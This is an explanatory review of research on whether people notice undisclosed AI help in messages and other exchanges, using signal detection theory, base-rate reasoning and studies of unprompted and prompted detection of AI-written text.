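# Can people detect hidden AI mediation from outcomes that are suspiciously smooth?

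## What is hidden AI mediation, and what would count as detecting it?

Hidden AI mediation is the use of artificial intelligence to shape the words, decisions, offers or prices that pass between people without telling at least one of the people affected. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it easy and common. In an invented example, two brothers have not spoken since a row over the sale of their father's house. The elder asks a chatbot for a conciliatory email, changes a line and sends it. The younger finds it warm and fair and replies that evening, and by the weekend they have agreed to split the proceeds. The chatbot wrote most of the email that ended the quarrel, and the younger brother does not know it was involved.

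He might have noticed that the email was better written than his brother's usual ones, and that the two made peace more easily than either expected. Both are smooth outcomes, meaning results with less friction than people normally produce. How strongly they suggest hidden AI mediation depends on how often people write well, or make up quickly, without help.

### The forms it takes

Research on the subject began with messages. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), Hancock, Naaman and Levy defined the term as communication between people in which a program acts for one of them by altering, extending or writing what they send. The elder brother's email fits this definition. So does much that nobody would call deceptive, since the definition covers everything from correcting a spelling mistake to producing an entire message. They already observed that senders commonly didn't mention the AI's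 part. Some later writers use the term more narrowly. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) use "AI-mediated" for messages that a person wrote with AI assistance and treat wholly AI-made messages separately. Here the term covers both.

An AI can also make the decisions while a person supplies the words. A freelance designer who lets a program choose what fee to ask for and when to concede has delegated the bargaining, even if she types every message to the client herself. Delegation here means letting an AI make a decision or negotiate on someone's behalf. Hancock and colleagues compare it to the principal-agent relation in economics, in which one party gives another some authority to act in its name. The authority handed over can range from very little, when someone picks one of three suggested replies in Gmail, to nearly all, when a program carries on a dating conversation unsupervised.

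An AI can also take part in a conversation while appearing to be human. European Scientist's *Can AI affect our trust in other people* describes recorded calls in which telemarketers talk to a computer system that plays pre-recorded speech, unaware that no person is on the line. A program that joins a group chat under a human name does the same thing with better technology. Openly artificial assistants fall outside the subject. Hancock and colleagues exclude Siri and Alexa because they do not represent another person. Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, likewise distinguish AI that people address as an agent from AI that works on messages between people. An AI posing as a human in a group chat is hard to classify this way, because the other members believe they are dealing with a person.

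Finally, an AI may set the terms between the parties. For example, a rental site's software might set the nightly rate that host and guest both accept, or a complaints service's software might propose the refund. The software shapes the result without changing anyone's words, so definitions based on messages do not cover these cases. *Amplifying Minority Voices*, a 2025 study of AI in group decisions, also distinguishes four patterns: people relay AI text, people pass on selected AI views, an AI rewords what people have said, or an AI collects input from several participants and shares it. None of these patterns covers an AI that sets a price.

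Any of these is hidden if someone involved doesn't know about it, and that person need not be the recipient. For example, a receiver may use software to scan incoming messages for signs of lying without the sender's knowledge. Users often have a reason to keep quiet. Zhu and Molnar (2025) point out in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* that senders have a motive to conceal AI use if they expect others to think less of them for it. The loss they fear is the disclosure penalty, which is the fall in trust, liking or payoff that follows when a person is known to have used AI. Exposure is the discovery of undisclosed use by any means other than the user's own admission, as when the younger brother finds the chatbot window open on a shared computer.

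Estimates of how many people write messages this way depend heavily on the question. In a YouGov poll of 2,442 US adults in February 2026, 13% had used an AI feature built into a messaging app to draft a message in the past month, 13% had used one to rewrite or edit a message, and 67% had used no such feature. The question didn't cover copying text from a separate chatbot, as the elder brother did. In Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report* (2026), based on 2,000 US adults in December 2025, 45% used AI to write or edit personal messages, emails or social media posts. Regular use is less common but rising. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that 17% of Americans used AI to write at least weekly in 2026, up from 12% the previous August. These surveys measure how many people use AI, but a recipient would need to know what share of messages AI has touched.

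### What "smooth" can mean

"Smooth" can refer to three largely unrelated properties. The first is fluent language, with correct grammar, an even tone, no typos and well-organized paragraphs. The second is easy or generous agreement, as when the other side accepts the first offer or concedes more than it had to. The third is low variation in a series of outcomes, such as a price that hardly changes.

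AI text is often both fluent and agreeable. Hancock and colleagues cite early work finding that suggested replies in text messaging used phrases like "sounds great!" more than people's own answers did. But AI text can have one quality without the other. A program can refuse every request in a well-written email, or accept a bad offer in three clumsy words.

Low variation differs from both because it cannot be seen in a single case. Suppose one shop charges 98, 103, 95 and 104 for the same item in four successive weeks, and another charges 100, 100, 101 and 99. Both average 100, but the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 13.5 at the first shop and 0.5 at the second. A customer who buys once from each shop sees two ordinary prices. Only someone who has kept a record of the prices can see the difference. Economists who keep such records use price screens, which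 are statistical tests for signs of coordination or automation in market prices, such as unusually low variance.

### What counts as noticing

The younger brother shows unprompted suspicion if he reads the email and thinks "he got a chatbot to write this" when nobody has raised the subject. Sensing that something is odd isn't enough, because he may well find the email too good and conclude that his sister-in-law wrote it.

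Now suppose a friend shows him the email and asks whether a person or an AI wrote it. His answer is a case of prompted detection, which means judging whether something came from an AI after being asked to judge. The question itself alerts him to the possibility of AI. Zhu and Molnar argue that people have limited attention and may overlook that possibility until something brings it to mind. Someone could therefore be quite good at telling AI text from human text but never suspect it unless asked. It is also possible to suspect AI everywhere and be right no more often than chance.

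An analyst with thousands of emails, deals or prices can use statistical inference to test whether the whole collection looks different from what people alone would produce. This works even if no reader was suspicious, and the analyst can often get an answer without being able to identify which items an AI touched. The method doesn't help the younger brother, because he has only one email.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

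Prompted detection is the easiest of these to score, but scoring it properly takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of AI cases that a judge correctly calls AI, and the false alarm rate is the share of human cases that the judge wrongly calls AI. Neither is enough alone, since a judge who says "AI" to everything has a perfect hit rate. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, reports that researchers still make the mistake of testing people on only one kind of case. False alarms also harm the people wrongly accused. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, quotes Molnar on the growing number of lawsuits over students whom colleges failed or expelled on suspicion of using AI.

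Signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s, combines the two rates. It assumes that every message leaves the judge with an impression of some strength, here an impression of having come from an AI. Human messages produce a bell curve of such impressions, and AI messages produce another, centred further up the scale. The curves overlap. The judge picks a threshold and says "AI" whenever the impression exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

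d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means guessing. This simple version assumes that the two curves have the same width, which is often untrue of real data.

In Wixted's example, two people try to tell faces they have seen before from new ones. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones, which makes 84% correct. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to know half of the new ones, which makes 74% correct. Both have a d′ of about 2.0, meaning they tell old faces from new ones about equally well. The second person scores lower because they say "yes" more readily. In the same way, a warning about AI could make readers call more messages AI, and so raise their hit rate, without making them any better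 at telling AI messages from others.

### Why a polished message proves little

Even an honest d′ does not tell the younger brother what to think about the email in front of him. For that he needs the base rate, the share of all messages that are AI-assisted. The following numbers are invented. Let 30% of messages be AI-assisted, and let 60% of those read as polished, against 40% of the rest. Out of every 100 messages, 18 are then polished and AI-assisted (0.30 × 0.60), and 28 are polished with no AI behind them (0.70 × 0.40). The probability that a polished message is AI-assisted is

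0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 39%

Before he read the email, the probability that the elder brother had used AI to write it was 30%. The email's polish raises that to 39%, so the elder brother probably still wrote it himself. A clumsy email would have lowered the probability to 22%.

With the same numbers, accuracy is a misleading measure of detection. A reader who calls every polished message AI and every other message human is right 60% of the time. A reader who calls every message human is right 70% of the time, because 70% of messages have no AI in them, but has a hit rate of zero. The first reader is less accurate but has a weak ability to tell the two kinds of message apart, with a d′ of about 0.5.

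This result depends on the 40% rate at which people write polished messages without AI. If that rate were 10%, a polished message would have a 72% probability of being AI-assisted. If it were 60%, polish would carry no information about AI use. There is some reason to expect the rate to rise. Hancock and colleagues suggested that the relentlessly positive replies Gmail offers could shift language norms even among people who do not use them. In a survey of 921 US workers by the website Omni Calculator, 30% said they catch themselves writing or talking in an "AI style" without using an AI tool. The survey points the same way, but it deserves little weight because it is a company's poll about self-perception. Other kinds of smoothness can also occur without AI. A seller may take the first offer because she is moving abroad on Friday, and a price may stay the same for a year because a supply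 contract fixes it.

Weak evidence adds up, however, for someone with enough of it. If an analyst knows the 60% and the 40%, and finds that 46% of a large collection of messages are polished, the AI-assisted share follows directly:

(0.46 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 30%

With 10,000 messages, the margin of error from sampling is about five points either way. With 100, it is nearly fifty, which makes the estimate nearly useless. A small error in the assumed rate of polished messages among unaided people can also throw the estimate off, and collecting more messages doesn't fix this. If unaided people write polished messages 42% of the time and the analyst assumes 40%, the analyst will estimate an AI share of 30% when the true share is 22%.

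Researchers who use software to measure AI text on a large scale face this problem too. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the AI share of whole bodies of text, including US consumers' complaints about financial companies. For the complaints, the estimate was 1.5% before ChatGPT could have had any influence, which is effectively the method's false alarm rate, and 17.7% by August 2024. Growth had slowed by then, but the researchers could not tell whether people had stopped taking up the tools or their output had become harder to recognise.

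*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages and corrects for the detectors' misses and false alarms, using pages from before 2022 to help estimate how often detectors flag human writing. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI on one in ten pages in a sample of 10,000 from July. Pew's figure may be lower because it counted only pages that AI had written or substantially edited, and because it was the share flagged by a single detector, with no correction for misses. Detectors can miss a lot, and one that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the AI text in languages other than English. Pew looked only at pages in English, but that cannot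 explain its lower figure, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

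## Do people suspect AI when nobody has mentioned it?

A reader who kept those estimates in mind might think slightly less of every polished message, since some required no effort from the sender. In November 2024, Zhu and Molnar ran an online experiment with 647 US adults to test whether people do this without being reminded of AI. They didn't mention AI in the recruitment notice or the opening instructions, and they called the survey "Social Perceptions in Interpersonal Communication".

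Each participant imagined receiving one of four emails from someone called Alex: a close friend's thanks for help with a broken leg, a stranger's application to be a nanny, a job applicant's cover letter, or a colleague's comments on a marketing proposal. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, and the researchers lightly edited them. The prose was highly polished. The grateful friend, for example, writes that "you stepped in like a ray of sunshine".

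The researchers then told one group that Alex had written the whole email, a second that a chatbot had, and a third that either could have written it. They told a fourth group nothing. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. On the combined scale, 0 is the average rating for that email and 1 is one standard deviation on a single trait.

| What participants knew about the email | Mean impression of Alex |
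|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| A chatbot generated it | −0.94 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |

People who knew nothing about the email's origin rated Alex only 0.04 higher than people who were certain Alex had written it, a difference well within chance. People who knew about the chatbot rated Alex 1.33 lower for the same words, and some called Alex lazy and insincere, so indifference to AI does not explain why the first two groups gave similar ratings.

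About seven months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 654 new participants. As Dolan reports, they added new kinds of message, including texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, a social media post about an internship and a dating profile. They also asked how much effort the sender had put in. Participants who knew nothing about the source assumed as much mental effort as those who knew a human had written the message. Both experiments appear in the version published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026.

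People who often use AI for their own messages were no more suspicious of other people's messages, although Zhu and Molnar had expected them to be. Molnar (2026), in an article for the news site The Conversation, adds that frequent users were slightly more forgiving when they knew about the AI, but formed essentially the same impressions as everyone else when they did not.

One limit of the experiments is that participants imagined the sender and had nothing at stake. The researchers also inferred suspicion from the ratings, because asking participants whether they had thought of AI would have prompted the thought, but an average may not reveal a few suspicious readers. The second experiment dates from about mid-2025, and people may have grown warier since.

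### From ratings to a probability

The group who knew that the email could be either gives a way to estimate how likely people thought AI was. Zhu and Molnar assume that an impression formed under uncertainty is a weighted average of the two impressions formed under certainty:

I(uncertain) = p(human) × I(human) + p(AI) × I(AI)

Here I is the mean impression and p is the probability that people give to each origin. Since the two probabilities add up to one, the formula can be rearranged:

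p(AI) = [I(uncertain) − I(human)] / [I(AI) − I(human)]

= (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) = −0.26 / −1.33

This comes to about 19% with the unrounded means. So even people who were reminded that a chatbot might have written the email rated Alex as if it probably hadn't. The same calculation for the group who knew nothing gives a figure just below zero. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that group's discount is 0.08, which corresponds to a probability of about 6%.

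Zhu and Molnar consider 19% too low, because 46% of their participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But 46% is again a share of people, not of messages. Participants had used AI for messages on an average of 2.25 of the 14 days (16%), and presumably sent other messages on those days without it. Many of those uses would also have been edits, whereas the experiment asked about an email that a chatbot had generated in full. The 19% estimate may therefore have been about right, or even too high.

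The better evidence that people overlook AI is the difference in ratings between the group who were told nothing and the group who knew the writer might or might not have used AI. Neither group knew how this particular email was written. If the first group had already been allowing for AI, a reminder should have made little difference, yet the second group's ratings were 0.30 lower.

The 19% also depends on the formula being linear, so that every extra point of probability lowers the impression by the same amount, and it may not be. Zhu and Molnar point out that people may think it worse to accuse an honest friend than to be fooled by a lazy one, and so give senders the benefit of the doubt. If readers thought AI use was 40% likely but applied only half the penalty, they would rate Alex at about 0.12, almost exactly what the experiment found, and 19% would be too low. If even a slight suspicion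 of AI lowered their impression disproportionately, 19% would be too high. The average would also look the same if one reader in five were certain that a chatbot wrote the email and the other four had no doubts about Alex.

People may also prefer to believe that their friends write their own messages. Participants guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used AI to write or edit a message, but that only 34% of people close to them had. In the ratings, however, closeness to the sender made no consistent difference. The implied probability of AI use was 18% for the friend's email, 20% for the colleague's, 24% for the nanny's and 14% for the job applicant's.

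### Why the thought does not arise

Research on lying offers one explanation. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people presume honesty until something triggers doubt. Until then, they believe what they are told, and "the very thought that maybe we shouldn't does not even come to mind". A trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, a strange manner, a claim the listener knows to be false, or a warning from someone else. Levine thinks this default serves people well, because most people are honest most of the time. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, he adds that people couldn't possibly check every piece of information they receive.

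A warm email from a friend contains none of these triggers. Truth-default theory also allows for people who keep believing after they become suspicious. In Levine's first experiment on deception, even participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious leaned towards believing what they heard. People who knew that either a human or a chatbot could have written Alex's email behaved similarly, giving ratings much closer to those for a human writer than to those for a chatbot.

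But the theory is about lies, and an AI-written email need not contain any. The elder brother in the earlier example may mean every word of the apology that the chatbot wrote for him. The younger brother assumes that his brother wrote it, so the theory has to be extended to cover assumptions about authorship as well as honesty.

Zhu and Molnar's own explanation is simpler and doesn't involve honesty. They propose that people with limited attention overlook AI until something brings it to mind. In an earlier study with other colleagues, Molnar asked Americans in May 2021 to judge people doing risky things such as visiting a crowded bar. Participants who had no reminder of vaccination rated the behaviour as no riskier than did participants who knew the person was vaccinated. Participants judged much more harshly when the researchers raised the question of vaccination without answering it. Nobody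 had told the participants anything they might disbelieve, so a presumption of honesty can't explain the result.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart for email. Both predict that people who hear nothing about AI will assume a human writer, and a researcher's remark about chatbots could either trigger doubt or simply remind people that chatbots exist. The finding about frequent users is a slight problem for the attention account, since someone who used a chatbot for an email in the morning might be expected to have chatbots in mind when reading one that afternoon. It is less of a problem for truth-default theory, because a person's own habits are no reason to doubt someone else.

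The adaptive lie detector account, which Levine and Street (2024) compare with truth-default theory in *Lie–truth judgments*, holds that people weigh whatever information they have by how informative they think it is, roughly as Bayes' theorem prescribes. Under this account, people don't assume honesty by default, so they don't need a trigger to become suspicious. Zhu and Molnar's participants guessed that 32% of Americans used AI for messages at least weekly, so under this account they should have rated Alex slightly lower without any prompting. The experiment found no sign that they did, though it could have missed a very small drop.

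The adaptive account better explains the effect of the reminder. A researcher who shows people an email and then mentions chatbots gives them some reason to think a chatbot wrote it. Part of the 0.30 drop may therefore come from people thinking chatbot use is more likely, and Zhu and Molnar's design cannot separate this from the effect of attention.

### What polish does for the writer when nobody suspects

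Readers who don't allow for AI will attribute whatever it adds to the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI adds. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their views on three political proposals, first as a rating from 0 to 100, then as bullet points, then as a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT turned one of these into a new paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited the AI version in only 23% of cases and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63%.

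Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs and their writers without any mention of AI. The analysis excluded AI paragraphs that the writers had liked less than their own. On scales from 0 to 100, AI assistance made the text seem 23 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer. It made the writers seem 8 points more confident, nearly 10 points more optimistic and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. Readers also thought the writers were richer and better educated. AI assistance multiplied the odds of a reader placing the writer in a higher education band by 5.3.

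The effects were smaller but still clear when the AI only improved or rewrote a full paragraph. People whose own paragraphs made them seem unconfident gained 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained less than three. The writers therefore seemed more alike, with the standard deviation of perceived confidence falling from 24.1 to 20.5, but nobody could notice this smoothing from one paragraph.

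Readers also acted on these impressions when money was involved. In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues gave 802 new readers 20 pence per round and let them pass some of it to the writer of a paragraph, who would receive three times that amount and could choose how much to return. Readers passed on 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 2.49 pence where AI had changed readers' impressions a lot and 0.58 pence where it had changed them little. In a separate experiment with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did.

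Röttger and colleagues measured only the net effect, so some readers may still have suspected AI and rated the writer lower, while the better prose more than offset this. Zhu and Molnar's experiment avoids this problem because all of its groups read the same text.

The benefit may be small or absent when AI only touches up writing that is already competent. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) took six real posts from before 2020 and had two AI models rework each one in four ways. Each of 214 LinkedIn users rated one original and three altered posts without being told that AI might be involved. Alteration changed perceived trustworthiness by 0.016 on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.093 to 0.125). The change in perceived transparency (how openly a post seemed to share what readers need to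 judge it) was just as small.

A small gain from light editing fits both this study and the trust game, since the upper end of that interval is about 3% of the scale and 0.58 pence is about 3% of the money that readers had to give. When instructed to add an idea that was not in the original post, the model produced posts that readers found 0.23 points more trustworthy than those it had only refined. Readers had no way of knowing that the added idea was not the author's.

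After participants rated the posts, Joos and colleagues asked them whether a human had written each one without AI. Participants identified 43% of the altered posts as AI and wrongly said the same of 22% of the originals. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6, which is weak but better than guessing. Joos and colleagues call the result near chance because only 49% of all answers were right, but that percentage is a poor measure of detection, since three-quarters of the posts were altered, people leaned towards "human", and "don't know" counted as a wrong answer. The same people's ratings a few minutes earlier had shown no sign of this ability. Either the question prompted them to look for AI, or some had already noticed it and did not mind.

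In a closing questionnaire, 64% of participants agreed that they had based their ratings on whether a post sounded like AI, and these people had rated the altered posts slightly lower than the originals. The 64% is not a reliable measure of unprompted suspicion, because Joos and colleagues asked the question only after participants had spent several minutes judging which posts were AI, which may have affected their memory of what they had been thinking earlier.

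### Accusations in book reviews

Outside experiments, some people bring up AI on their own. *Does a typo prove you're human?* (Hindi, 2026) describes "Did AI write that?" as a new online insult. To see how often readers make this accusation, Dibia (2026, *Is This Book AI-Generated?*) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers in eight categories in February and March 2026. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and Dibia checked 50 of the scores by hand.

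The model flagged 38 reviews (4.4%), two of which contained no accusation. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews), 5.7% for gardening and 0.8% for American history. Excluding the generative AI books and the two mistakes, the rate was 2.8%.

These reviews show that some readers suspect AI without being prompted, and that such suspicion is uncommon among published complaints about most kinds of book. The figures don't measure the share of readers who suspect AI. Dibia looked at unhappy customers, deliberately collected extra one-star reviews, and used the reviews that Amazon ranked as most helpful. Satisfied readers may suspect AI less often, and some readers who suspect it never write a review. Buying a book from a stranger also differs from getting an email from a friend.

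The high rate for generative AI books probably had more to do with particular books than with their topic. All 13 accusations in that category fell on three titles, and the rate was only about 3% in each of the two other categories of books about AI. The high rate is therefore weak evidence for the attention account, in which a book about chatbots raises suspicion by keeping chatbots in the reader's mind. Two of the three titles were self-published, and self-published books drew more suspicion across the whole sample. AI may well have written more of the self-published books, though Dibia did not establish who or what had written any book.

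Accuracy therefore can't be worked out, except in a few cases. Two reviewers were certainly wrong, because the books they accused were published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Reviewers of some gardening books gave much better evidence than a feeling about the prose, such as apparently AI-generated pictures or an author who did not seem to exist. Even this does not prove that AI wrote the text. Of the 36 real accusations, seven gave no evidence, and the most common grounds were the style of the prose (eight reviews) and shallow content (seven).

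Smoothness played a limited part in these suspicions. Some reviewers cited repetitive structure or frequent dashes, which are features of fluent AI prose. But reviews that alleged AI authorship also complained much more about thin content and poor presentation than other critical reviews did. Many of these readers seem to have suspected AI because it would explain why the book was bad. A warm, clear and useful message doesn't give readers that reason to suspect AI.

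Molnar leaves open the possibility that people sometimes suspect AI in real life, and he names universities as a place where they may already be too vigilant. He told Dolan that he and Zhu are now testing whether high stakes, such as grades or hiring, raise suspicion, or whether people become wary only after a bad experience of their own. Their first experiment gives little support to the idea that high stakes raise suspicion. Of the four emails, the job cover letter produced the lowest implied probability of AI, though only about 40 people in each group read it and none of them was really hiring.

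## Can people tell AI-written text from human text when asked?

Even when asked directly, most people do little better than guess. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%. In 17 studies, researchers expressed no confidence that people could beat chance; in six, they reported that people could; and in the other seven, they drew no firm conclusion. The studies differed too much for Ramos to pool them, but people did worst on text. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%. One came from 576 Hungarian readers, who correctly identified the author of narrative texts 66% of the time, and the other came from a live conversation.

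Both ends of the range come from unusual cases. The 28% is the hit rate of 20 language instructors trying to spot machine translations, and the 100% comes from two poetry experts who each picked out an AI poem. The count of two in 24 also understates how well readers did, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges, as if each had read only one text. In one study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy course spotted AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. By Ramos's method, even a perfect score from two judges has a margin of error that reaches down to 34%, so this study could not have counted as better than chance.

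Other estimates are also a little above 50%. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers found in searches up to October 2024, puts accuracy on text at 52%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 66%, so true accuracy could be below chance or modestly above it. In *TURING* (2026), Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues had 214 people judge 500 texts, half of them AI-written, across ten genres, and found an accuracy of about 59%. If the judges had no bias toward either answer, that would be a d′ of about 0.5, close to the 0.6 of the LinkedIn users whom Joos and colleagues tested. News may be harder to judge. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people rated how likely news texts were to be machine-made, and their ratings of AI and human texts differed by only 0.04 standard deviations.

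### Early experiments and misleading cues

People were no better at telling AI text from human text before ChatGPT. In 2021 Clark and colleagues recruited 780 online workers to judge short stories, news articles and recipes. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* that the workers were right 58% of the time about text from GPT-2, an early language model, and 50% of the time about text from its successor, GPT-3. Clark and colleagues also tried brief training, but Dibia notes that it raised accuracy only to about 55%.

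*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) is the best-known study. In six experiments, about 4,600 people read self-introductions in the form of OkCupid dating profiles, Airbnb host profiles and Guru freelancer profiles. Stanford HAI, Hancock's institute, reports that they told AI text from human text with 50% to 52% accuracy.

Zaitsu and colleagues report these readers' reasons for their answers: 40% focused on content, such as mentions of family and life experiences, 28% on grammar, including the use of "I" and "my", and 24% on tone, such as warmth or monotony. Many took a mention of family or a sentence in the first person as a sign of a human writer. Such a cue works only if people use it more than AI does. But people's profiles often use "I" and mention children and dogs, and a language model that learns from text people wrote does the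 same. Hancock worried that a developer who knew what readers expect could make AI text seem "more human than human".

Readability misled people in the same way. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words. A person had written one passage, and GPT-4o had written the other as a continuation of the same source. Participants said which passage was easier to read, then which one a human had written. Among those who received no feedback, the odds of a correct answer were almost eight times higher when they had found the human passage easier to read. They were taking the more readable passage to be the human one, which is the opposite of treating smooth prose as a warning sign. However, asking about readability first may have encouraged participants to connect it with human authorship.

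The same participants expected AI to write stiffly. They were better at telling the two apart when GPT-4o's passage used more nouns and sounded more prepared than the human one, and worse when it was livelier. In an earlier study that Milička and colleagues describe, experienced teachers were slightly better than novices at spotting AI-written texts among good essays by learners of English, but failed to spot them among poor ones, apparently because they did not expect AI to write badly.

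Zaitsu and colleagues tested whether some ways of judging work better than others by grouping 390 Japanese adults according to how they explained their answers. The explanations ranged from "just a feeling" through attention to wording or sentence structure to what the researchers call higher-order pattern recognition. The last group did best but still scored near chance. As in the LinkedIn study, accuracy is a poor measure of skill, because seven of the eight texts were AI-written and answering "neither" counted as wrong.

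### Readers who do recognise AI writing

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) report a very different result in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They took 150 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic, and had an AI write a counterpart to each with the same title and subtitle. Freelancers read the articles in batches of 60, for two dollars an article. They judged whether a human or an AI had written each one, rated their confidence and explained their decision in a paragraph.

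Russell and colleagues first tested five readers, four of whom seldom or never used AI for writing. On the first batch of articles, where the AI text came from GPT-4o, these four caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, a d′ of roughly 0.1. The fifth reader edited AI-generated text every day and got almost everything right. The researchers then hired four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth reader's, and all four did about as well. Together the five experts caught 93% of the AI articles in that batch and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3. The inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, and the experts rated theirs at 4.4.

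Only the five experts went on to the other four batches. These included text from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, which was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, and some AI text that the researchers had tried to disguise. The experts' majority vote was wrong about one of 300 articles. They had received no training or feedback on their answers.

These were the cues that they mentioned most:

| Cue | Share of explanations | What the experts associated with AI |
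|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Words that AI overuses, such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | Predictable patterns, such as "not only ... but also" and lists of exactly three things |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | No small errors |
| Originality | 24% | Safe writing without surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22% | Formal quotes in which every speaker sounds the same |
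| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation, or irrelevant detail |

The experts treated perfect grammar as a sign of AI, but they relied much more on particular words and patterns. The inexperienced readers used cruder versions of the same cues. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words AI favours. They also took any neutral tone as a sign of AI, which caused many false alarms in a set of newspaper and magazine articles. And they believed that people write more grammatically than AI does, when the reverse is true.

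Individual experts varied a good deal in accuracy, which the majority vote doesn't show. Across all five batches, a single expert caught 87% of the AI articles on average and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. One expert caught only 17% of the o1-pro articles because they took contractions and slang as signs of human writing. Experts could also be misled when a journalist used a word like "delve". Half of the articles in the experiment were AI-written, so at those average rates about 94% of the articles a single expert flagged would be AI-written. If only one article in 20 were AI-written, that share would fall to about 45%.

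It is also unclear what made the experts accurate. The obvious explanation is their experience of writing with AI, but they also edited or wrote for a living, and that experience may matter as much. Zaitsu and colleagues found that how often people used AI for writing made little difference to their accuracy, and Milička and colleagues found the same for AI use in general. Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough. Ramos includes studies in which surgeons, university lecturers and admissions staff read documents from their own fields, and most of them were right between 50% and 60% of the time. *Can Humans Tell?* found that subject expertise was associated with better accuracy, but not enough to raise the average above chance.

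The experiment compared professionally edited human articles with articles written entirely by AI, and Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts or scientific papers. The younger brother's email is even further from what they tested because it is short and private, and because he, unlike the participants, isn't being paid to write a paragraph about what he reads.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, extended the finding to other languages. Their 19 judges, all native speakers who study or work with language models, averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages. They were nearly perfect on Chinese questions and answers and on English peer reviews. The judges noticed that the human texts contained more names, numbers and places, reflected the local culture better, and varied more in length and style. But a judge of Arabic tweets scored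 50.1%, and a judge of Vietnamese Wikipedia articles scored 50.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute these low scores to the shortness of the tweets and to the large amount of Wikipedia text that language models learn from. Only one person judged each set, so the scores may partly reflect the individual.

Nobody appears to have repeated Russell and colleagues' experiment with the models of 2026, so it is unknown whether experienced readers can still recognise AI text. Some of the cues have weakened. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI fiction, calls AI style "increasingly fleeting" and notes that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em-dashes than earlier models did. But it also found that AI stories differ from human ones in their narrative choices, even with the surface style removed. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that software can still recognise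 the newest models' writing and identify the passages that reveal it.

### A test in which every writer had a chatbot

Unlike the earlier studies, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) asked judges a question that mostly had no right answer. Tabach had 21 people write short opinion pieces for and against remote work with access to a chatbot, and warned 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their writing. Then 251 judges compared pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". The judges didn't know that both writers had had a chatbot. They chose the warned writer's text in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons.

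Tabach found no feature of the texts that explained this. The two groups had copied about equally from the chatbot. The typical text in each group matched one of the chatbot's replies almost completely, with a median overlap of 0.98 for unwarned writers and 0.95 for warned ones, where 1 is an exact copy. Vocabulary, sentence length, pronouns and contractions were also similar across the groups. He concludes that the judges picked up on something these measures don't capture.

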